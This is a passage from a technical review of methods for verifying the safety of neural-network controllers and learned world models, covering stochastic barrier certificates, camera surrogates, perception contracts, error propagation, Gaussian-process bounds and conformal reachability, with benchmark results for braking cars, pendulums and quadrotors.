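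Some simulated cars crashed while braking fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes. If a simulator moves a car at its old speed throughout each step, a car that brakes from 20 m/s travels 1 metre too far with ten steps per second and 0.1 metres too far with a hundred. Finer steps eliminated these crashes, but nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained.

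A more basic mismatch affected the controllers supplied with the case study. In the written specification, the "brake" command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up toward the new target of 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the supplied controllers, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with a different setting.

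### Random disturbances in a learned model

If a learned model includes random noise, absolute safety may be impossible. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, instead bound the probability of leaving the safe set. In their models, a neural network predicts the next state and Gaussian noise is added to the prediction. The certificate is a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and is at most $\eta$ at the start. From any safe state, its expected value may rise by at most $\beta$ per step. Then

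$$P(\text{safe for } N \text{ steps}) \;\geq\; 1 - (\eta + \beta N)$$

The expected value of $B$ after $N$ steps is at most $\eta + \beta N$. Since $B$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state, a high probability of reaching such a state would push the expected value above this limit.

The guarantee weakens with every step. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, the bound is 98% for 100 steps and 89% for 1,000, and it reaches zero after 9,900 steps, or just over three minutes at 0.02 seconds per step. A better certificate cannot remove the limit entirely, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Every step has some chance of pushing the state out of a bounded safe set, and over unlimited time the state is certain to leave.

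To find $B$, Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into regions, bound the network in each with straight lines, and let an optimiser search for a suitable polynomial. These are their results with the finest division they tried for each network, except for the small pendulum network, where the coarsest was already enough:

| Model | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Regions | Probability bound | Time |
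|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 120 | 99.5% | 5 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 49% | 6 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 60% | 3.7 h |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 1 × 256 | 4,800 | 54% | 5.8 h |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0% | 2.9 h |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 9% | 26 min |

These are only lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be much higher. But the reported values of $\beta$ match these bounds only if $N$ is 1, so each bound covers a single step. Even for the small pendulum, where $\beta$ is 0.005, the bound would fall to zero within 200 steps. When a second controller corrects the motion in risky regions, in most cases $\beta$ falls to about 0.000001 and the bound reaches 95% or more. Running for 10,000 steps would then lower the bound by only about one percentage point.

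A newer toolbox from the same group, *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), finds such certificates faster than earlier tools, but its test systems still have at most six state variables. The usual bound also assumes that the unsafe region stays still, as *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) points out, so it doesn't cover a moving pedestrian. An engineer can add the pedestrian's position to the state, as the highway proof does with the other car, but then also needs a model of how pedestrians move.

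### How long "for ever" lasts

An invariant lasts only as long as its assumptions hold. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, 34 metres from a wall, and the proof assumes braking of at least 6 m/s². Then $q = 408 - 400 = 8$, and the proof guarantees a safe stop. If the car then brakes on ice at only 2 m/s², $q$ falls at a rate of $2 \cdot 20 \cdot (6 - 2) = 160$ per second. It becomes negative after a twentieth of a second, and the guarantee no longer holds.

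A proof with no time limit also requires a stronger error bound for the learned model. For a five-second proof, the bound only has to hold for five seconds, in the states the car can reach by then, but for a permanent guarantee it must hold throughout the invariant's region for as long as the car is in use, while its tyres wear and its brakes age. Engineers can measure the model's errors on test data, but this doesn't prove a bound on the errors elsewhere or in later years.

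The invariant is easiest to find when the machine has a safe state to retreat to. The car in front of the wall can stop and stay there indefinitely. A surgical robot pulling on an organ may have no such state, because if it freezes, the patient's breathing can still stretch the tissue, and if it lets go, the organ may spring back against an instrument. An engineer would first need a trustworthy model of the tissue to work out which positions the robot can hold safely.

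## Verifying a controller that sees through a camera

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives the state as numbers, such as a distance and a speed, but a controller with a camera receives an image. To compute the next reachable set, the verifier needs every image that the camera could take from any state in the current set. No equation gives these images, because they depend on the obstacle's appearance, the road surface, the weather and the sun.

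Letting each pixel vary independently doesn't help verify the controller. If a car moves 0.6 metres closer to an obstacle, the obstacle's edges shift in the image and some pixels change from road to bumper. A set of images that allows each of these changes independently also includes images with scattered bits of bumper, and the controller could respond to those in any way. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* that geometric formulas can replace the camera only in highly structured scenes, such as lane keeping or landing on a runway.

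The usual solution is a surrogate, a learned function $g$ that generates an image from the state $s$ and sometimes a few extra numbers $z$, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. With the controller $\pi$ attached, the action is

$$a = \pi(g(s, z))$$

This combined network has only a handful of inputs, even though its intermediate layers carry thousands of pixel values. A verifier can bound its outputs as it would for any other network, split its input ranges, and propagate the resulting sets through the equations of motion. The main design choice is what $z$ should be.

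### Random numbers as inputs

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trace the approach to 2022 work by Katz and colleagues. In that work, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A camera on the wing supplies a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the image, and a short formula sets the steering.

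Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a state and some random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The random numbers let the generator produce different images for the same state, just as the real view changes when the aircraft rolls along the runway at a constant distance from the centreline.

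A proof needs a range for each of the generator's random inputs. Katz and colleagues used two inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8. Their proof covers every image the generator can make within that range, but the inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which real conditions the proof includes. A wider range may add images that no camera would take, and it loosens the bounds. The generator was also too large to verify easily, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network with 232,000 parameters to imitate it.

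### One image per state

Geng and colleagues remove $z$ altogether. Their deterministic world model turns each state into a single grey image of 96 × 96 pixels, so the verifier only has to bound the state. They train it on pairs of states and camera images. If $I$ is the camera's image, $\hat I$ the generated one and $C$ the controller, training minimises

$$L_{\text{image}}(I, \hat I) + \lambda\, \lVert C(\hat I) - C(I) \rVert^2$$

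The first term is the pixel error, weighted towards the parts of the image that matter for control. The second penalises an image that makes the controller act differently than it does on the real one. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the second term reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018 on the mountain car benchmark, in which a small car has to gain momentum to climb out of a valley. It also reduced the difference between the surrogate's trajectories and the real ones from about 3% of the state range to 0.07%.

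The control term can also be too strong. Geng and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 100$, the pixel error was 3 to 11 times as large as without the term, while the actions hardly improved further. The surrogate then fits one particular controller instead of the camera. Even with a small $\lambda$, engineers who retrain the controller would be wise to retrain the surrogate too.

Geng and colleagues compared their deterministic model with a cGAN on four small benchmarks, using the same verifier and starting sets. With the deterministic model, the computed range of the robustness score was 1.9 to 69 times narrower, and the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. The range shrank most, from 0.963 to 0.014, in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The cGAN's sets stayed wide even for tiny starting sets because its random numbers always varied over their full range.

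These benchmarks suit a model without randomness. Geng and colleagues treat the camera as a function of the state alone, so each state has one correct image and the random numbers correspond to nothing real. On a road, such a model would have to use the same image for "20 metres from a parked lorry" at dawn, noon and dusk. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with large changes in lighting and with cluttered backgrounds. University of Florida's *New preprint*, the same laboratory's note on the first version of the paper, reports that the guarantees carried over to the real system, but the revised paper claims them only for the surrogate.

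Even without random inputs, most of the looseness in the computed sets comes from the bounds on the camera surrogate and the controller. Geng and colleagues measured how much larger the computed sets were than the sets that sampled trajectories filled. On average, those bounds accounted for 67 to 78% of the excess, depending on the benchmark, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest. For the largest starting sets, the bounds accounted for 83 to 96%. Splitting the starting set therefore helps, but the verifier has to choose which variable to split.

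To choose which variable to split, the verifier cuts a set in half along each variable in turn, simulates one trajectory from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the controller's actions along the two trajectories. It then splits the variable with the largest total. In the pole-balancing task, the cart's speed is invisible in a single image and hardly affects whether the pole falls within the horizon, but it changes the cart's position, and therefore the later images and actions. The verifier split this variable in 34% of its splits under the new rule, compared with 6% under a rule based on the safety property.

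For pole balancing, the new splitting rule left 8.2% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 17.9% for halving only the widest variable and 21.9% for halving every variable. For a braking car with four uncertain quantities, the new rule still left 56% undecided, compared with 61% for the next best rule. All the rules used the deterministic model, so these gains in coverage come from better splitting, not from removing the random numbers.

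### Lighting as an input

Akinwande and colleagues make $z$ a physical quantity again. In their model for colour images of a road, $z$ is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. An engineer can therefore see that a proof covers every sun height in that range. The proof doesn't cover fog, rain or oncoming headlights, which would need their own inputs.

The network first builds up the scene from the state, in stages that each double the resolution. Near the end it adjusts each channel $h$ of the picture according to the sun:

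$$h \;\mapsto\; (1 + \gamma(z))\, h + \beta(z)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions, so the geometry of the scene depends on the state, and the sun mainly changes how the scene looks. This probably works better for overall brightness than for shadows, which move with the sun.

Standard verifiers can already bound all the other operations in the network, since Akinwande and colleagues avoided those that are hard to bound, such as layer normalisation. The product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$ needs one more tool. If two numbers $x$ and $y$ have lower limits $x_l$ and $y_l$, then $(x - x_l)(y - y_l)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

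$$xy \;\ge\; x_l\, y + y_l\, x - x_l\, y_l$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$ and $y$, so it works like the straight lines around a ReLU. Three similar inequalities use the other combinations of limits.

Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 training drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, keeping the sun fixed during each drive and changing it between drives. The model learns to reproduce the recorded frames, and its training does not take the controller's response into account. It has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute on one graphics processor.

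The world model's colour images scored 0.82 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The test frames came from drives it had not seen. A GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. The comparison is not quite even, because the world model received the true sun height for each frame and the GAN did not. The GAN's training data are also unpublished, so it may have learned from different scenes.

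During verification, $z$ can take a new value at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. A proof that allows such jumps also covers a sun that stays still. However, allowing them loosens the bounds, and a counterexample could depend on a jump that no real car would encounter.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues introduced the most demanding test of these methods in 2025. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The state consists of the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and the controller chooses a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1 twenty times a second:

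$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u)$$

The camera image is 32 × 32 pixels, in greyscale or colour. One network, the perception head, estimates the distance from the image. A second network, with layers of 400 and 300 ReLUs, computes $u$ from this estimate and the true speed.

The starting distances range from 0 to 60 metres and the starting speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. A grid divides these states into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s, and the verifier must check each cell separately. The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. Unlike the five-second horizon of the cruise-control proof, it covers the whole run, because the car slows by at least 2.53 m/s² even without braking and so always stops within that time.

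With full braking the car slows at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By this calculation, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a state from which no controller could prevent a crash. A perfect verifier would therefore report these cells as unsafe even if the controller were perfect.

Akinwande and colleagues first sample 5,000 starting states and latent values in each cell and simulate them. If any of these simulations crashes, the whole cell counts as falsified, although some of its states may be safe. For the remaining cells, the verifier computes reachable sets forward, splits cells that are too loose, unrolls several steps at once, and finally works backward from the obstacle. The results are:

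| Surrogate | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| cGAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows use the same surrogate, so the drop from 3,868 unresolved cells to none comes from the verification method. Only one of those cells turned out to be unsafe. In the rest, the controller was safe on the surrogate, but the earlier bounds were too loose to prove it.

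Working backward settled 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells, compared with 2,208 for plain forward analysis, 551 for splitting and tighter relaxations, and 3 for unrolling. For the colour images, it settled 4,216 of the 4,677 verified cells.

The cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified took less than 10 GPU-hours, and almost all of the other 1,033 hours went into the cells they had left unresolved. A single GPU would need about six weeks to process the whole grid, even though the problem has only two state variables and uses images smaller than a typical desktop icon.

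The colour benchmark previously had no results at this control rate. Cai and colleagues had supplied a GAN for it, but the resulting problem did not fit in the memory of Akinwande and colleagues' GPU. With the world model as surrogate, their method resolved over 80% of the cells. The verifier had not yet processed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. These may well take longer than the resolved ones, since on the grey images the first 80% took 160 hours and the last 20% took 880. If the colour images follow the same pattern, the whole grid will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

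The colour result also depends on a change to the controller. The original benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, and Akinwande and colleagues substituted a convolutional one, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. To measure how much this mattered, they gave three perception heads 10 GPU-hours each on the same part of the grid:

| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error in distance |
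|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

Of the two small heads, which are similar in size and accuracy, the one with attention has half as many verified cells. The original head judges distance more than twice as accurately as either small head, but each of its cells takes about an hour to verify.

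Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their proofs hold despite rounding errors in the bounding software. Their guarantees also apply only to the surrogate, which no theorem connects to a real camera.

### World models that also predict motion

The two world models above only generate images. The equations for $d'$ and $v'$ come with the benchmark, and the verifier treats them as exact. The latent world models in many driving systems also predict the motion, as a sequence of latent states. A proof about such a model must account for both errors in the predicted motion and information missing from the latent state.

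The closest result is in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025). Its largest example is a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network steers the robot using the direction to the goal and 24 distance readings like those of a lidar. The readings and the robot's position make up a state of 26 numbers, which a learned encoder compresses to two.

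Full states that share the same pair of latent numbers can move to different places, so Reed and colleagues predict a set of possible next latent states instead of a single one. They restrict the encoder to a type of network for which they can map whole regions reliably, and they enlarge the unsafe regions in the latent plane to cover every unsafe state. A Gaussian process learns the motion from data, with a bound on its error. The verifier divides the latent plane into cells, records every cell that could follow each one, and searches the resulting finite graph for paths to an obstacle. If every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, so does every full state that the encoder maps to that cell.

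Building the map for the robot took about 1.7 hours, and the method then verified 48% of the latent plane. In a smaller example with six state variables, it proved that the system reaches its goal from everywhere. The same kind of analysis without compression ran for 51 minutes and proved this only for states already at the goal.

The guarantee holds with at least 99.99% confidence, because the mapping of regions relies on samples. It also assumes noise-free data, a fully visible state and a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can change. The robot is an easier case than a camera at a junction. With fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all 24 readings, so two numbers can in principle capture nearly all the information in them, whereas a camera image of a junction can't be summarised so briefly.

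The available guarantees for latent models that work from images are statistical. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, train an encoder and a latent dynamics model on camera images and measure the model's errors on held-out data. They use these measurements to calculate how large the error is likely to be at each step, and the planner keeps that much distance from states that a classifier marks as unsafe. In one test, a simulated arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. It kept to the limit in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for a similar planner without the safety margins. In another, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle and never touched the obstacle.

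The latent state is guaranteed to stay inside the computed sets with a chosen probability, provided that errors during use resemble those in the held-out data. The planner also propagates uncertainty through a linear approximation of the network around the planned path, which does not give a sound bound. Delgrange cites research on world models with measurable loss of detail as a sign that verifiable versions are feasible.

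### Bounding the perception error instead

An engineer can also leave the images out of the proof. If the perception network outputs a distance, the proof only needs a bound on the error in that distance. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 1 metre. The braking car from the previous section may hold its speed of 20 m/s for another tenth of a second if the wall is at least 27 metres away. A controller that holds this speed only when the estimate is at least 28 metres is therefore safe for any camera image.

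A perception contract makes this idea precise. It assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates, such as everything within 1 metre of the true distance. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions. With $h(x, e)$ for the estimate in environment $e$, $R$ for an invariant set of safe states and $f$ for the motion, they are:

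$$\begin{aligned} \text{conformance:} \quad & h(x, e) \in M(x) && \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every permitted } e \\ \text{correctness:} \quad & f(x, \pi(y)) \in R && \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } y \in M(x) \end{aligned}$$

Proving correctness involves no images, so a verifier can use the methods for ordinary controllers, and the perception network can be any size. Researchers have used such contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. Conformance is the weak point because proving it would again require a formula for the camera, so researchers check it on recorded data. The contract also requires the largest error, but figures like those for the braking benchmark are averages.

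Miao and colleagues tested a related idea on simulated cruise control with two widely used networks, one that detects vehicles and one that finds lanes. In rain and fog, the detector sometimes missed the car ahead, which a limit on distance error does not cover. They collected 45 scenarios in which the car broke a safety rule. They learned from data which true states could have produced each estimate, and had the controller respond to the most dangerous of them. This made 33 of the scenarios safe. They attribute the other 12 to conformance failures, in which the learned set of possible states did not contain the true one.

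Requiring a fixed limit on every error is strict, because a single bad frame breaks the contract. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use probabilities instead. They divide the states into tiles, collect 100 or 200 estimates in each, and count how often errors of each size occur. Since the counts come from a limited sample, they express every probability as an interval. A model checker then searches the resulting interval Markov model for the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals and returns a lower bound on the chance of success.

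For a version of mountain car that estimates its position from noisy images, the bound was 99.9% from two starting states. Both were easy because the car was already close to the goal and moving fast. The bound also depends heavily on tile size. On a simple waypoint-reaching task, halving the tile width raised the bound from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same system.

In this model, the controller and the equations of motion are known, and the disturbance in each image is independent of the one before. Real perception errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames independently, the chance of missing 20 frames in a row is $10^{-40}$. But if the cause is low sun, the detector may miss all 20 frames in one second.

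Peper and colleagues also check whether the intervals still fit data from a new environment. In the waypoint task, their confidence in the model was 65 to 78% when the environment had not changed. It fell to zero in all ten environments with a strong bias in the estimates, where the true success rate was between 2.5 and 50.5%. They left out weaker biases because they could not classify them clearly. The reported confidence is the median over all tiles, so it could stay the same even if the model were wrong in almost half of them.

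Both contracts and interval models require an estimate to compare with the true value. Some controllers, including those that Geng and colleagues verify, map the image directly to an action without outputting a distance. For these controllers, an engineer has to use a surrogate or add a separate perception network.

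## From the learned model to the real world

The proofs so far apply to a real machine only if there is a known limit on how far the model's predictions can differ from real outcomes.

Recorded data alone can't establish this limit, because the machine could behave in any way in states between the recorded ones. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. An engineer therefore has to choose an assumption and justify it.

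### How a small error grows

Let $g$ be the learned model together with the controller, and $G$ the real machine with the same controller. Suppose that a single prediction is never off by more than $e$, so $\lVert G(s) - g(s) \rVert \le e$ in every state the machine visits. Suppose also that $g$ stretches the difference between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step. If $E_t$ is the distance between the real state $s_t$ and the predicted state $\hat s_t$, then

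$$E_{t+1} \;\le\; \lVert G(s_t) - g(s_t) \rVert + \lVert g(s_t) - g(\hat s_t) \rVert \;\le\; e + L\,E_t$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, the limit is $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. After $K$ steps it is

$$E_K \;\le\; e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1}) \;=\; e\,\frac{L^K - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is exactly 1, every term in the sum is 1 and the limit is $Ke$. With $e = 0.01$ and $K = 50$, small changes in $L$ matter a great deal:

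| Stretching factor $L$ | Limit on the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 |

If each step lasts 0.02 seconds, an error of one centimetre per step can grow within a second to 50 centimetres with $L = 1$, or to almost 12 metres with $L = 1.1$. With $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds $e/(1-L) = 0.1$ metres, however long the run. A controller that steers back towards the lane's centre limits the error in this way because it brings different trajectories closer together.

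A verifier can compute $L$ from the learned model and the controller, and only $e$ depends on the real world. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every error pushes in the worst direction. Reachability analysis usually gives a tighter result by enlarging the computed set by $e$ at each step, but it requires the same $e$.

### Certified approximation of known equations

An engineer who knows the true equations can prove the error bound outright. The equations could also go straight into a verifier, but a small ReLU network is often easier to analyse than formulas with sines and square roots. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, train a network $N$ to imitate known equations $f$. They then prove that for every state $x$ in a chosen region

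$$\lVert f(x) - N(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Every motion of the original system is then a possible motion of $N$ with a disturbance of at most $\varepsilon$. A safety proof for $N$ that allows for this disturbance therefore also holds for $f$.

To prove the inequality, the program divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces $f$ with a linear approximation plus an interval that provably contains the approximation error. A network verifier then searches the box for a state where $N$ could differ from $f$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. If it finds one, the program checks that state against the original equations. The check either confirms the violation or shows that the approximation was too coarse, in which case the program halves the box and tries again.

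The method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for nine small systems, including a water tank and a steam governor, in 3 to 193 seconds each. An earlier solver did not finish within an hour on seven of the nine systems.

Another of their experiments shows why a good test score can't replace such a proof. A network predicted the next 50 states of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier still found 1,955 counterexamples and certified only 97.2% of the region. The network can be used in the certified part if a further proof shows that the machine stays inside it.

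The method can also compare two networks. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on recorded motion, then trained one with 67,000 parameters to imitate it. Certifying the small network took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, although the system has only three variables. The number of boxes can grow exponentially as variables are added. The result compares the small network only with the large one, which may not model the real world accurately.

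Certified approximation is therefore only as accurate as the equations it relies on. It suits a quadrotor in still air better than a tyre on gravel or a pancreas, because engineers have no equations for the last two that they can trust enough for this method.

### Smoothness and Gaussian processes

If the equations are unknown, an engineer can assume that the real dynamics change gradually from one state to the next. Suppose the model is off by 0.01 in a tested state, and its error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between states. Then the error is at most 0.02 everywhere within 0.02 units of the tested state, and enough tests can bound the error across a whole region. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists such limits on the rate of change as one of three main sources of guarantees from data. The others are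 sampling statistics and known structure, such as the fact that a larger input always produces a larger output.

Gaussian processes use a more refined smoothness assumption. From the recorded data they compute a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the data and grows further away. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs in two states should be. Mathematically, a kernel amounts to a list of basic patterns $\phi_j$ with weights $\lambda_j$. A function built from these patterns has a norm that measures its complexity:

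$$f = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j, \qquad \lVert f \rVert^2 = \sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Rapidly varying patterns usually have small weights $\lambda_j$, so using them makes the norm much larger, as *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains.

If the true function has a norm of at most $B$ and the measurements contain no noise, the bound that Reed and colleagues use for their latent models applies:

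$$|\mu(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\,\sqrt{B^2 - d}$$

Here $d$ can be as large as the part of $B^2$ that the data already account for. With $B = 2$ and $d = 3$, the error is at most $\sigma(x)$. But if the true norm is 4, the error can be as large as $3.6\,\sigma(x)$, and a safety proof based on $B = 2$ may be false. For noisy measurements, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives a bound that also depends on $B$ and holds with a chosen probability.

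Engineers rarely know $B$. According to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), reasonable prior knowledge generally gives no upper limit on the norm, and the rules of thumb that engineers use instead invalidate the safety guarantees. The paper proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) notes that the whole assumption also depends on choosing the right kernel. *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* (2026) uses such bounds to keep a vehicle on a planned path, but acknowledges that the assumption may seem restrictive when the functions are unknown.

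A physical model makes the assumption easier to defend. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the Gaussian process learns only the difference between a prior model and reality, so $B$ limits the complexity of that difference. For a car on dry asphalt, the difference may well be small and smooth. But a kernel meant for gradual changes does not fit the edge of an ice patch, where grip drops within centimetres, or a gripper touching tissue, where the forces change abruptly.

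### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs neither equations nor smoothness. An engineer measures the model's error in $n$ new cases, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 901st smallest error. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The probability that it stays within the limit is therefore at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This works for any model, though a bad model gets a large limit.

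The formal requirement is exchangeability, which means the order of the cases carries no information. Successive moments of one drive don't meet it, because a large error at one moment makes a large error at the next more likely. Engineers therefore treat each drive as a single case.

A guarantee for a whole drive has to limit the error at every step. The simplest way is to divide $\alpha$ equally among the steps. With 50 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.002, and with 1,000 drives the limit at each step is the 999th smallest error. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 drives are too few because the required rank exceeds 1,000. A method that needs fewer drives scores each drive by its largest weighted error and sets a single limit on that score.

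### Conformal reachability

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine these limits with reachability analysis. They train a controller and a neural dynamics model, then calibrate the model's errors on 1,000 trajectories. The model predicts one path from a given starting state. They then surround each predicted state with a region as wide as the calibrated error at that step. The starting state passes the safety check if none of these regions contains an unsafe state.

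Calibration measures the accumulated error after each number of steps directly, so the method does not need the stretching factor $L$. But each check covers a single start and not a box of them, so the method also has to sample starts. If $|V|$ of $N$ sampled starts pass, the theorem gives

$$P(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; \left(\frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

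The square root allows for an unlucky sample of starts, and $\delta$ limits the chance that even this allowance is too small.

Ma and colleagues use $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the square root about 0.03. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the guaranteed probability is only $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83$. The real probability may be much higher, but the guarantee would allow 17 failures in 100 runs. Checking more starts hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 0.855 with these values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$. A smaller $\alpha$ raises this limit but also widens the regions, so fewer starts pass.

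All seven tasks are simulated, and they include balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane, flying quadrotors and a navigation task with 72 dimensions. In the pole task, controllers from five existing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new method's controller kept a high guaranteed probability through at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The lane-following car starts within 0.35 metres of the centre at about jogging speed and must stay within 0.7 metres of it. On some quadrotor tasks, existing methods matched the new method's horizon, but only because their learned controllers kept the drones roughly in place.

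The method also assumes that the controller knows the full state exactly, which Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem.

### Average coverage and individual starts

The theorem requires the conformal regions to contain the real trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every fixed start. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over randomly drawn starts, and neither of the two methods that Ma and colleagues use for whole trajectories changes that. Suppose that a tenth of the starts are near the edge of the lane, and that the regions contain the real trajectory for all other starts but for none of these. Average coverage is then 90%, which satisfies the average guarantee for $\alpha = 0.1$, even though coverage is zero for a car that starts near the edge.

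A small correction to the overall probability accounts for this problem. A run is safe if its start passes and the regions contain its trajectory. If a share $x$ of all starts would pass, and the regions fail in at most a share $\alpha$ of runs, then at least $x - \alpha$ of the runs are safe, even if every failure falls on a start that passed. The theorem uses the slightly larger $x(1-\alpha)$. Replacing it with $x - \alpha$ lowers the result from 0.829 to 0.826 when all 2,000 starts pass. The correction is larger at $x = 0.5$, where the product of the first two factors falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

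This correction doesn't help an individual patient. A surgical robot's 90% guarantee could hold on average even if the regions failed for every patient with scarred tissue, as long as these patients made up no more than a tenth of the total. An engineer can calibrate separately for such a group, but only after learning that it exists and collecting enough data from it. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 trajectories, the coverage from a particular set is usually within two percentage points of 90%.

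Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested on real hardware controllers that have a related guarantee. They simulate runs with random starting states and disturbances. If no run fails, they can claim with a chosen confidence that the failure rate is below a chosen limit. They then enlarge the range of starting states and continue training. For a pole on a cart, the final range was 6 times as large as the one from classical mathematical proofs, and for a quadrotor it was 224 times as large.

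The controllers also worked on a real cart and a real quadrotor, even under severe disturbances. Controllers from the end of training did better than those from the first stage, which had smaller verified ranges. This is encouraging evidence about those two machines, but the guarantee covers only the simulated starting conditions and disturbances. Curcio and colleagues note that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones.

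### A new policy, city or hospital

Calibration data reflect the policy that produced them. A retrained controller may brake later or drive closer to the kerb, and so reach states where the model is less accurate. Delgrange criticises current estimates of a world model's error because they often assume a fixed data distribution while the policy keeps changing. Certified approximation and Gaussian process bounds are more robust to such changes because they hold in every state of their region, however often the machine visits it.

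Pedestrians and other drivers react to the car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes how this creates a circular problem, in which a new policy changes how pedestrians behave and so invalidates the calibration the policy relied on. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate after each change and give conditions under which the process settles.

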